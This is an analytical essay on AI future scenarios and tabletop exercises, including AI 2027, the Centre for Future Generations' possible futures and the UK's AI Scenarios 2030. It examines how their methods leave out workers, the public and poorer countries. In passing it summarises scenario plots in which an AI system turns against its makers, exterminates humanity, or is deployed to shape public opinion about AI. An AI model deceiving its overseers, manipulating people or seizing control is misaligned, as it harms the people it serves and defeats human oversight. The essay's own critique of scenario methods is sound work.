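# Whose interests AI future scenarios leave out, and how that affects strategy

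## What are AI scenarios and wargames, and what does it mean to be left out of one?

An AI scenario describes one possible future shaped by artificial intelligence, step by step from present conditions. Researchers, companies and governments write scenarios because they have to make decisions about AI before they know how it will turn out, and working through a story can bring up problems that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. Many scenarios, though not all, come without a probability. A vignette is a short scenario told as a story, usually along one line of events. A tabletop exercise is a wargame that people play by talking. A facilitator describes a scenario as it unfolds, and each player takes a role, or "seat", and decides what that role would do.

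Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 77 published definitions, counted the words in them and found more agreement than the complaints suggest. They conclude that a scenario is set in the future, deals with outside forces, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story or description, and belongs to a set of deliberately different alternatives. The 26 most frequent words in the definitions include "future", "event", "environment" and "system", but none means a person or a group of people. The oil company Shell does include "the main actors and their motivations" in a definition reprinted in the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, but it does not specify who counts as a main actor.

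Whoever organizes a tabletop exercise decides who is left out by choosing the participants. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes a discussion of a scripted scenario, led by a facilitator who gives updates to keep it moving. *Tabletop materials*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, NIST, describes the participants as staff who already have duties under the plan being discussed. Choosing those staff makes sense for a drill about a server failure, because they are the ones who will have to respond, but it makes less obvious sense when the subject is the future of a whole society.

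### From war rooms to AI 2027

The first formal war games trained officers in 19th-century Prussia. In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts, mainly at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, extended them to international crises involving political leaders as well as armies. They took the word "scenario" from film and theatre. In one account relayed by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to RAND's Herman Kahn because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Shell then brought the method into business. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), its planner Pierre Wack had observed that forecasts fail during major shifts, just when a firm most needs them. Shell's approach developed into intuitive logics, now the standard workshop method. AI scenarios are more recent. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history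 of 2022, then built each following year on the last until he reached 2026. He wanted to avoid the storyteller's habit of picking an ending and arranging events to reach it. He and four co-authors later published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a much longer scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Millions have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to a 2026 forum post, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

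### Predicting, exploring, persuading

Whether an omission is a fault depends on what the scenario is for. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. For AI, it helps to broaden the third type slightly to include persuasion, because people who describe a route to a target usually want their readers to take it. The three purposes used here are therefore predicting, exploring and persuading.

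A forecaster may leave out anybody whose presence would not change the forecast. Kokotajlo's 2021 vignette mentions workers who lose their jobs to automation only in one parenthesis, as the losers in an economy that is otherwise doing well, and remarks that this is not very different from what has often happened before. As a forecast, this implies that job losses on this scale will not much alter the course of events by 2026. That may be right, and if it isn't, the mistake is a forecasting error that can be criticized without a theory of justice. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, rates the vignette's overall record as good, though Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. He also lists misses, including a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

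An exploratory scenario is meant to raise possibilities its reader had not considered, and it only has to be likely enough to deserve a busy person's attention. Because the bar for likelihood is lower, omissions are harder to justify. Leaving out a group can be a mistake even if the group would probably do nothing, because the unlikely case in which it acts may be the one worth preparing for. Researchers at RAND noticed a version of this problem early. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) thought the main weakness of past defence scenarios was that analysts usually wrote them for a crisis the client had already picked. Much later, Heath and Lane (2019) argued in *Science-Based Scenario Design* that stronger nonmilitary factors could improve military analysis. However, a scenario can include such factors as variables without representing any people.

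Scenarios meant to persuade must meet yet another standard. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. *AI 2040* calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. The case for such a plan depends on its results, so readers need to know whom those results affect. If some group would suffer heavy losses that nobody has counted, the recommendation lacks support even if every event in the scenario could happen. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program also warns that planners who strongly desire a goal are tempted to make it look easy to reach, and gives the Japanese war games for the Battle of Midway as an example.

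In practice the purposes overlap. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and makes no recommendations, but they also hope it will start a conversation about how to steer toward good futures. Börjeson and colleagues count people who never asked for a scenario among its users. An official can treat a forecast as advice even if it was not intended that way, and an omission that was harmless in the forecast may then do harm when it carries over into policy.

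### Four ways to figure in a scenario

"Left out" can mean several things, because a group can be part of a scenario in four ways.

- It **helps write** the scenario, by drafting it, joining the workshop or commenting on drafts. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used its own staff and senior fellows for its AI scenarios and took structured feedback from outside experts in advanced AI.
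- It **acts** in the scenario, so that its choices change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise this normally takes a seat, or else a facilitator who announces what the group has done.
- The story follows its **viewpoint**. A viewpoint character is a person or body whose knowledge, aims and choices the reader sees from the inside.
- The scenario **counts** its gains and losses, in figures or in words.

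A scenario's cast is everyone in it who acts or has a viewpoint. People who only help write the scenario, or whose losses appear only in a total, are not part of the cast.

Suppose an insurance regulator commissions a scenario in which AI agents take over claims handling. Two experienced claims handlers join the drafting workshop and correct some mistakes about the work. The finished text follows the head of the regulator through eighteen months of meetings, and a chart near the end shows 40,000 handlers losing their jobs. The handlers helped write the scenario, and it includes their losses, but they do nothing in it. They don't strike or tip off a journalist about wrongly refused claims, and the reader never learns how they see what is happening. Policyholders do act in the scenario, since their complaints force the regulator to step in after nine months. But nobody showed a policyholder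 the draft or worked out what the refused claims cost them.

A scenario can count people without describing how they live. The forum post notes that in *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, while the economy roughly doubles every year. From that employment rate alone, a reader can't tell whether everyone else lives well on a secure share of that growth or depends on somebody's goodwill.

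A group can act in a wargame and still be thinly represented. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI companies are running war games and infers that they are preparing for a political revolt against their products. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, describes the same exercises, in which companies rehearse for "the day after" a major AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack, and hurry to brief members of Congress. He considers this an old script from cybersecurity policy that takes catastrophe as inevitable, assumes the public will panic, and uses fear of the scenario to get Washington to act. In a game built on that script, the public has a large part, but only as a hazard for the players to respond to. If nobody in the room has reason to doubt that people would panic, the game cannot test that assumption.

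### Who is missing

A stakeholder, in the broad sense, is anyone who can affect a course of action or is affected by it. An affected group consists of people, or other beings with interests, whose lives a scenario would change whether or not they can influence it. For AI scenarios the usual candidates for the missing are these:

- displaced workers, whose jobs AI systems take over;
- people in poorer countries, who may live with the effects of decisions that a few rich states and companies make;
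- data workers, who label, record or check the material from which AI systems learn;
- the general public, as voters, customers, patients and neighbours of data centres;
- future people, who will inherit whatever proves irreversible;
- animals;
- possibly AI systems themselves, if they have or come to have interests.

AI systems are an unusual case because they are often among the most active characters in a scenario. The scenario may describe what they do but not how things go for them.

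Lacking a voice in the exercise is different from lacking power in the world, and not all of these groups are powerless. The general public has plenty of power, since voters can remove a government and depositors can empty a bank, whether or not anyone spoke for them in a workshop. Animals and people not yet born have no such power over the next ten years, and a proxy in every exercise would not give them any. Data workers are harder to classify. One is easy to replace, but a game could usefully explore whether thousands acting together could hold up the training of a model. A group can also have a voice but no power, as when residents send a delegate to a workshop whose findings go to a ministry that has already decided. Hamann, Hichert and Sitas favour bringing stakeholders in, but warn in *Participatory scenario planning* that a process that ignores differences in power can entrench those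 differences.

Leaving a powerful group out of a scenario may make its events inaccurate. When the group has no power, the events may still be right, and any mistake would be in judging how bad the outcome is and how much it would be worth giving up to prevent it.

### Unfair, or also wrong?

Critics can object to leaving people out of a scenario because it is unfair or because it makes the analysis wrong. The first objection does not depend on the second. People arguably deserve some say in plans that could leave them without a livelihood, even if their input would not change any estimate. The claim that omission makes the analysis wrong is empirical and could turn out to be false.

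Advocates of wider participation tend to make both complaints at once. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers that use scenarios, quotes the view that scenarios are "always selective and political". It then reports that, moral arguments aside, participation can make simulations of the future more realistic for a wider range of people. "Realistic for" could mean that the scenario describes the world more accurately, or that more people recognise themselves in it. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) credits stakeholder involvement with raising both the validity and the credibility of scenarios, but people may trust a scenario more because they helped make it, even if it is no more valid. The agency's review covered 52 studies and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits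 claimed for scenarios of any kind. Only one of the studies concretely measured the effect on how organisations perform. It will be hard to show that wider participation improves scenarios while there is so little evidence that scenarios help at all.

There is also a case for including only a few actors. A scenario is a sketch, and as the U.S. Climate Change Science Program points out, too much detail distracts from the large patterns. Every scenario leaves out nearly everybody, so a critic has to show that a particular absence changed a conclusion. But the program also observes that choices about process, including who takes part, often get little thought or aren't recognised as choices. The case for including only a few actors doesn't apply when nobody made that choice deliberately.

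They also retell a case in which an omission clearly changed an estimate. In a 1960s crisis exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran, the players had a figure for the jet fuel available locally to support a rapid American response. One participant realised that the true supply was ten times larger, because Iranians cooked and heated their homes with kerosene, which could be used as a substitute. The missing fact was about ordinary households, but the participant corrected the figure without any Iranian householder taking part.

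## How do the methods for building scenarios decide who appears?

Scenario methods rarely include a step for choosing who appears in the story. The steps for picking a question, listing causes and shortening that list largely decide it. The choice is easy to miss, but when a team publishes its method, readers can use it to find where a group dropped out.

### Intuitive logics, step by step

Intuitive logics has many versions, some with five steps and some with fifteen or more. *A decision-analysis-based framework for analyzing stakeholder behaviour in scenario planning* (Cairns, Goodwin and Wright, 2015) describes the basic sequence. A team starts from a focal issue, typically a decision that one organisation faces. It lists the political, economic, social, technological, ecological and legal driving forces that will shape the issue. It then works out which forces cause or follow which others,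 and clusters them into a smaller number of broader factors.

The team then ranks the factors, arranging them from left to right by their impact on the focal issue and moving each one up or down according to how uncertain its outcome is. The two factors that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty become Factor A and Factor B. The team gives each of them two extreme outcomes and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations.

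Suppose a call-centre company wants to know whether to replace most of its staff with AI over the next five years. Its managers list the price of an AI-handled call, the law on telling customers that they are talking to a machine, customers' patience with machines, and unemployment in the towns where the centres are. Any of the first three could make the plan fail. Local unemployment hardly affects the plan, and might help it by making the remaining posts easier to fill, so the managers put it at the low-impact end of the chart. If the council of one of those towns used the same list, with the focal issue of how the town will earn a living in ten years, it would put unemployment at the high-impact end. Both placements are correct, because "impact" in this method means impact on the focal issue, which somebody chose before the team started listing factors.

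The uncertainty ranking can also remove people, though less obviously. If all the managers agree that 2,000 people will lose their jobs whatever happens, the loss counts as certain and can't become Factor A or B, however large it is. It can still appear in all four stories as a constant, but the stories are meant to be compared, and no comparison between them will be about what happens to the staff.

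Clustering tends to turn people into quantities. In slides on the method, George Wright gives the example of a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing". Its forces include developers' interest in inner-city projects, demand for buy-to-rent property and the availability of cheap brownfield sites. Tenants may be included as part of demand, but only the level of growth, high or low, goes forward to the next step, so nobody asks what tenants might do, such as go on rent strike.

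The basic method does allow for stakeholders. A facilitator can ask participants who else has an interest in the issue and how those people might act to protect it. As Cairns and colleagues point out, though, this is optional, and scenario builders do it only when they consider the stakeholders' actions relevant. They have to judge whether a group matters before doing the exercise that might tell them. (Critical scenario method, the extension that makes the step compulsory, is a response to this gap.)

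Senior managers of a single organisation usually make that judgment, working with an outside facilitator, according to *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019). More sophisticated projects choose team members for their different perspectives and bring in "remarkable people" with unconventional views. But the basic process does nothing to offset differences in status, so a junior participant may keep an unpopular opinion quiet. People outside the group have no chance to speak, and Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, describe those directly affected as largely remote from the decisions of the powerful.

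The basic method also leaves out the client, even though the client's concerns shape the whole story. Wright and colleagues explain that this focal organisation is not an actor in its own scenarios, which describe the surroundings it will have to cope with. AI scenarios mostly break with this convention, since AI companies and governments are their obvious clients and also their main characters.

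A company is entitled to build scenarios around a question about itself, and in most jurisdictions corporate law gives its stockholders a special status. But even a purely selfish company has a reason to consider other stakeholders, because powerful ones will probably act if a scenario threatens their interests, and their actions may change what happens. A government has less excuse for a narrow focal issue, because the people it leaves out are its own citizens.

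### How 25 parameters became nine

Two factors are few for a subject like AI. The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis, which can handle more, to build *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios written mainly for policymakers. The method lists several parameters, gives each a few possible values and examines the combinations.

The team chose its initial 25 parameters for "decision relevance". A parameter qualified if changing it would alter strategic decisions, such as where to invest billions in AI, what international agreements to make or what safety researchers should work on. This criterion serves the same purpose as the focal issue in intuitive logics. A development that ruined a region without affecting such decisions would not qualify.

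The team then looked for parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible, and kept nine. It classed the others as "upstream", meaning too far back in the chain of causes, or "downstream", meaning mostly a consequence of something already on the list. (The published lists contain only 22 parameters: nine core, ten upstream and three downstream.)

Four of the nine parameters concern what AI systems can do and how safe they are: economically useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, and alignment methods that still work when humans can no longer check the results. The other five concern developers and governments: whether one developer has a clear lead, whether America's lead over China is narrow, whether anyone can download the most powerful models, whether US–China rivalry is escalating, and whether a multilateral safety agreement exists. Each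 parameter is defined so that the answer can only be yes or no.

| Parameter | What counts as "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public backlash | Over 70% of people in the US, Europe and China want AI development stopped altogether | Dropped as upstream |
| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least 5 percentage points over the baseline | Dropped as downstream |
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs | Kept |
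| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors | Kept |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to outpace the other in AI, for example by investing over $10 billion | Kept |

Four of the dropped parameters measured something about ordinary populations: backlash, job loss, how many people use AI, and how many Americans think it is conscious. None of the nine that remained measures what a population thinks or does. The public does appear in the definition of adequate guardrails, as potential victims of misuse that kills more than a million people. The filter did not single out the public, since it also removed a global recession, the supply of chips and a Chinese move against Taiwan.

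The Centre for Future Generations is only partly right to call backlash upstream because it makes a treaty more likely. If that were its only effect, a reader who knew whether there was a treaty wouldn't also need to know how angry people had been. But the centre also says public pressure could stop companies from scaling up their models, and none of the nine parameters records this. It would presumably show up as automated AI research never arriving, just as a technical dead end would. A policymaker would want to tell the two apart because an election might remove a political limit but not a technical one, and by then the companies could have chips and plans waiting.

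The case for dropping job loss is weaker. The argument is that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the parameter for automated AI research partly captures. But autonomy doesn't determine whether an employer dismisses people, retrains them or lets them leave over ten years. The project's finished scenarios reflect this, since in two of the five main storylines unemployment rises particularly where labour protection is weak.

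The thresholds also help determine who is left out. If half of Americans wanted AI slowed down, three states banned new data centres and dockworkers refused to unload chips, this still wouldn't count as public backlash under the published definition. Keeping the parameter unchanged would have included the public only at its most extreme, and a useful version would have needed a lower threshold.

### What one more parameter would cost

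Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 (2⁹) combinations. A tenth parameter would double that to 1,024, and all 25 would give more than 33 million. So the team was right that it had to cut most of the list.

It then removed those of the 512 that contained pairs or triples of values it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority on that scale. It also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team did this because it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought these futures were unlikely.

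The Centre for Future Generations publishes four such rules. Read as strict exclusions, they would leave 210 combinations. Two of the rules together allow 5 of the 8 possible combinations of three parameters, another allows 7 of 8 for a different three, the last allows 3 of 4 for a pair, and the ninth parameter can take either of its two settings (5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210). The team reduced the remaining combinations to about ten scenarios by grouping similar ones and deciding which clusters were "must-have". Much of the selection therefore depended on judgment about what was relevant to strategy.

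This makes the doubling less of a problem than it sounds. Adding a tenth parameter raises the number of pairs to check from 36 to 45 and the number of triples from 84 to 120, so the work increases but doesn't double. Readers would still get about ten scenarios. The main drawback is that a scenario about backlash might replace one about something else, and the centre could reasonably have decided that the backlash scenario wasn't worth including.

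Lack of independence is a less convincing reason for excluding backlash, because the nine parameters that were kept aren't fully independent either. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of everyone, and a narrow American lead over China is less than a year, so both can't hold if the front-runner is an American company. The pruning rules also allow escalating rivalry only if AI research is automated.

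The writers would then have had to tell readers how the same arms race goes with and without public consent, including whether a government that has lost public support can still build data centres, keep a project secret and retain its engineers. Treaties might also differ with public pressure. Governments frightened by an accident could agree to license a few companies, while governments frightened by their voters might have to ban the technology outright and then find the ban hard to relax. The scenarios could also cover strong backlash without a treaty, where voters in one country force a halt and its rival carries on.

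### How far the dropped factors come back

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns, in the takeaways that introduce the finished scenarios, that many people underestimate how much society may resist the changes AI brings. The parameters did not limit what the writers could include. Job losses come up repeatedly, and four of the five main storylines include protests, though these mostly have little effect. In one, the dangerous models are already on the internet and nobody can recall them. In another, the protesters demand transparency and don't get it. After a near-miss with bioterrorism, governments do tighten biosecurity, but AI development continues.

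The fifth storyline, "Diplomacy", by contrast, gives the public some power. It assumes from the start that public concern drives governments to act, and millions of "AI-refusers" avoid the technology and begin to influence European policy.

The comparison does not appear again, however. Each of the five storylines splits into two endings, depending on things such as whether a huge training run works, whether alignment research succeeds, and whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it. None of the splits depends on what the public does. A minister could read all ten endings and still not know what would change if resistance were stronger or weaker than expected, even though the Centre for Future Generations warns that people misjudge resistance.

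### AI 2027 and the limits of reviewers

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without a list of parameters, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Once they had the first ending, they wrote several versions of a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

The process lets the authors include any group they think would matter, such as truck drivers in March 2027, but nothing prompts them to ask whether a group would matter. Because each period builds on the one before, early absences can carry forward. A movement that does nothing in the first three periods has no leaders, money or allies in the fourth unless the authors go back and add them. They had a chance to make such additions when they started again from scratch.

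The other checks were the tabletop exercises and the comments on drafts, which came from dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work, among others. An exercise can show that a president or a company would behave differently from what the authors expected, but only if somebody plays that part. Expert readers can catch an impossible amount of computing power or a procurement process that moves too fast, and they can notice a missing actor if it's one they deal with. They can also notice a missing outcome. The team at the Centre for Future Generations had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and reviewers' comments led it to add an ending in which the rivals settle into a long, armed stalemate.

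Such a pool is probably much worse at noticing people whom none of its members has had reason to think about. An expert on export controls can point out that some chips would get past a ban. The same expert is unlikely to know how long a nurses' union takes to call a strike, and a draft that doesn't mention nurses won't prompt the question. The centre tried to guard against one bias by excluding people with direct industry affiliations from its group of 20 experts, and it asked the group whether the scenarios represented the key actors. It also acknowledges that it gave priority to technical and governance expertise and that some perspectives may be underrepresented. *AI 2027* sought outside views by planning thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. That could bring in what the reviewers missed, though only from people who have read a long AI forecast and have time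 to write another.

The two projects were not independent of each other. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, were on the centre's expert list. The centre also took early cues about parameters from Kokotajlo's 2021 vignette and used the *AI 2027* team's computing forecasts as an upper bound for its own. If both projects give the biggest parts to AI companies and two governments, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent projects.

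### Do experts favour what they know?

Research on technology foresight gives some reason to worry about expert panels, though it mostly concerns technologies rather than people. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi and Fantoni, 2020) reviews the psychology of judgment, identifies the parts of a foresight exercise where biases are most likely to appear, and gives examples of the distortions that could result. It describes the field as new and calls for more research, so it is more useful for finding where biases might occur than for judging how serious they are.

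Foresight exercises are rarely checked directly against outcomes because they seldom make claims that anyone can score later. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) compares experts' expectations from an exercise on medical devices with what the technology had achieved five years later, and reports both false positives and false negatives. It attributes these errors to cognitive and motivational biases, especially the experts' failure to keep thinking in terms of what a device is for. This explanation is an interpretation of the recorded errors, and all the evidence comes from one industry.

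*Biais cognitifs et choix technologiques*, by Hussler and Rondé, is the study closest to the parameter problem. It uses a French survey in which 1,200 experts rated the importance of 1,150 technological options, and tests whether the ratings depended on the respondents' expertise. It reports that ratings and expertise matched. This need not be bias, since people may go into a field because it is important, or understand its importance better once they are there. Either way, a ranking by "impact" depends partly on who does the ranking. A panel of specialists in AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy and national security would probably rate developers and great-power rivalry highly.

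Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that top experts were too optimistic and concluded that Delphi surveys have an advantage over small panels of specialists. A Delphi survey questions a group of experts over several rounds and lets them revise their answers. The Centre for Future Generations borrowed elements of Delphi, but its group of 20 people was still closer to a small panel. A larger panel of the same kind of specialist might only reproduce the same ranking with more confidence.

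None of these studies tests whether people from affected groups would choose better parameters. Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke (2020) note in *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* that even discussions of how biases affect particular steps of the scenario method are rare. Someone could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving the centre's original parameters and its two criteria to a second panel of trade unionists, local officials and small employers, and seeing whether public backlash still came out upstream.

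## Whose viewpoint do published AI scenarios take?

The best-known AI scenarios mostly follow AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, and the AI systems themselves. Other people sometimes change what happens, but they usually appear as approval ratings, protests and unemployment rates. That judgment rests on a handful of texts, so it helps to start with a larger body of work for which counts exist.

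### Who writes scenarios in computing research

Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that use scenarios to explore an emerging technology. They found 555 records, then dropped 436 after reading the abstracts and 60 more after reading the full papers, leaving 59. Twenty-one of these are mainly about AI, and all but one date from 2022 or later.

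The reviewers then graded how much say participants had. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted people, for instance by asking them to rank options. In 13, participants could alter scenarios that the researchers had drafted. In 17, participants helped create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers. In 5, they were at least equal partners who helped design everything and had authority over the outcome. Only 3 papers involved no participants.

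Researchers in this literature normally ask people for some input but rarely make them equal partners. Adding up the counts for each level shows that experts alone wrote the scenarios in 30 of the 59 papers, non-experts alone in 12, the two together in 15, and language models in 2. An expert here is someone with a professional background in the technology or the field where people use it. In 19 of the 21 cases where researchers only consulted people, experts alone wrote the scenarios.

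Twelve papers aimed to help a marginalised group imagine its own technological future. Five involved Black, Indigenous and other communities of colour, four involved people with disabilities or chronic illnesses, two involved Indigenous peoples in Africa, and one involved Iraqi refugees in Australia. Only one of the twelve is mainly about AI, so these papers make up 1 of the 21 on AI and 11 of the 38 on other technologies. The real gap is probably smaller, because the reviewers sorted each paper by its main objective. For example, they put a study of chatbots for migrant workers' health care under "stakeholder needs", where 12 of the 22 papers are about AI.

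The review covers research papers from a single library, so it leaves out the public scenarios that ministers and journalists read. Its participation grades also record who wrote or judged a scenario, not whose viewpoint the story takes, and a group of refugees could write a story from a prime minister's viewpoint.

### Presidents, researchers and AI agents

This section compares public scenarios from *AI 2027* (with both its endings), the five storylines in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, and the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). These three sets were hand-picked. All are in English and come from Western organisations, and a different selection might give a different picture.

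*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and tries to be concrete enough for others to check years later who was right. It tells most of the story from the outside but sometimes describes what a character is thinking. The American president is used to flatterers who betray him later, and wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. China's leader has always preferred factories to software and finally gives in to the hawks in his party. Agent-4, an AI system that turns against its makers, considers which of its preferences are its real goals. In the race ending, one paragraph opens with the perspective of human decision-makers, and the next opens with that of Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designs. The main text never takes the perspective of a displaced worker, hospital patient or foreign citizen in this way.

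The story's closest equivalent to a displaced worker is an AI researcher. By June 2027, most of the humans at OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, can no longer contribute anything useful. Some haven't noticed and get in the way of their AI teams. Others watch the performance figures climb. The best work longer and longer hours because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months. The story convincingly describes people becoming useless at what they are good at, and the description would apply equally well to a translator.

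Other workers are covered in a paragraph set in late 2026, under the heading "AI Takes Some Jobs". In it, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. Many people fear losing their jobs in the next wave, and there is "a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC".

The employment evidence in late 2026 is mixed, which seems to support this passage, but a passage that predicts both losses and gains will fit almost any mixed evidence. AI 2027 prints a panel of figures for the same year, including OpenBrain's revenue ($35 billion), its computing costs ($40 billion) and AI's share of American power capacity (2.5%). A figure for employment, wages or job losses would have made the passage easier to check, but the panel has none. Readers can therefore compare the business forecast with real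 company accounts, but can only say that the jobs forecast sounds about right. The line about junior software engineers comes closest to a test, since it names an occupation and a direction, but "turmoil" could mean a fall of 5% or 50%.

This is a weakness by the authors' own standard, regardless of one's view of fairness. If they aim to be accurate, they need numbers in forecasts about workers as much as in forecasts about data centres.

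### What the public can change

The public in *AI 2027* has some influence, although the Washington protest has no stated consequences. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House knows how unpopular AI is and tries to placate people with job training and unemployment insurance. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment, and the backlash leads Congress to issue subpoenas. The government tightens its control over the company, partly because of worries about jobs.

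The story then splits into two endings, depending on a committee vote. In the slowdown ending, the ten people overseeing OpenBrain vote 6–4 to slow down, and *AI 2027* gives public pressure and the members' own fears as the two reasons. In the race ending, the public backlash is the same, but the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

Changing the result takes two votes. At the most important moment in the story, public opinion either helps win them or doesn't. The scenario doesn't explain what makes the difference, which anyone hoping to bring about the slowdown would want to know. It could be a larger protest, an election three months away instead of a year, or pressure from a committee member's family. Still, the public has more influence here than at the forks in CFG's storylines, none of which depends on what the public does.

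In the race ending, the public soon loses its influence. Most Americans favour negotiating a pause with China, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he carries on.

One protest in the story does get a clear result. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when the company's employees object. The authors say that experience at OpenAI helped inform the scenario, so they may know more about how AI company employees behave than about how teachers or dockworkers do.

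AI 2027 has job losses mounting by 2028 in both of its endings, and it deals with the people affected in one sentence, which says the AIs in government handle the transition so skilfully that "people are happy to be replaced". That sentence is almost identical in the ending where AI exterminates humanity and the one where humans settle the solar system. The scenario's explanation is that enormous growth raises tax revenue and politicians who take AI advice become unusually generous. That might work, but the sentence also rules out political opposition from a very large number of people who have lost their occupations within months and have every reason to organise. A forecaster would want a probability that these people would be happy.

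In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI to the public in May 2028 with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. Two months later, Americans greet a treaty with China rapturously, and the vice president's poll numbers rise sharply. A reader can't tell how much of the public's support for the treaty comes from their own judgment and how much from the AI's persuasion.

Leaving groups out is easiest to defend in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Counting the effects on nurses or Kenyans separately would not make that outcome any worse. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. If so, a missing group matters to this ending only if it could have changed something by that month,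 about a year after the Washington protest.

This defence doesn't work for the slowdown ending, because people survive in it and, although everyone has "enough", inequality soars. Some people do makeshift government jobs and others live on a basic income. The authors spend several paragraphs on whether such a life would be good for humanity as a whole, but don't ask who would find it hardest.

### Countries that watch

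America's allies learn little about OpenBrain's models in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it defined "deployment" as release outside the company, so the British government doesn't find out about the models OpenBrain keeps in-house. When a memo leaks, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the summits don't lead to a pause.

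Poorer countries have a smaller role. In the slowdown ending, the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" as they recognise that they matter less and less. That one sentence covers about two billion people. Later, basic income and foreign aid end poverty in developing countries too, and most of the world comes under a federal government that is called the United Nations but that the US obviously controls.

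The narrow cast of *AI 2027* could be an accurate forecast that a few people will decide and nobody else will get a say. The story is partly about people being left out. It treats the concentration of power as a danger and discusses at length how the committee might seize power permanently. It argues that control by Congress would already be an improvement, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. At one point the committee members wonder whether their AI should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they mostly avoid the question.

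When a scenario leaves out Brazil and Nigeria, readers can't tell whether the omission reflects a considered judgment that they won't matter or a failure to think about them. Two sentences on what Brazil tried and why it failed would remove the doubt and give a Brazilian diplomat a specific claim to dispute.

Some other affected groups barely appear. In January 2027, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, to train Agent-2. These workers appear as an expense, with no mention of what they earn or whether they could slow the project down by stopping. Animals appear at the end of the race, when their genomes and some brain scans go into the same memory bank as ours. AI 2027 describes AI systems' elaborate aims and plans, but contains little about whether anything is good or bad for them.

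### The view from London

The Government Office for Science has a different purpose. It wants to give the British government a shared baseline for thinking about AI, so that departments can test their policies against five futures, and it assigns none of them a probability. Its glossary describes scenarios as stories that let people understand "what it feels like to live there", but the five narratives do little of this. Each describes the state of the world under the same six headings, from AI capability to global cooperation, and none includes a named person. They read more like briefings than stories, which a busy official may prefer.

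The team calls its framing "deliberately techno-political" and notes that its six main uncertainties don't explicitly focus on the effects on society. It suggests that policymakers may wish to work out the consequences for job quality, loneliness and inequality themselves. That is a fair warning, but departments use a shared baseline to avoid starting afresh, and some will skip this extra work too.

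The Government Office for Science's scenarios go further on workers than the other two sets. After comments from peer reviewers, the Office made job displacement one of its six uncertainties and scored each scenario on it from 1 to 5. Displacement in these scenarios doesn't depend only on what AI can do. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but 1 and 3 for displacement. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both score 3 for capability, but the first scores 2 for displacement, with stable unemployment in Britain, and the second scores 4, with unemployment at recession levels.

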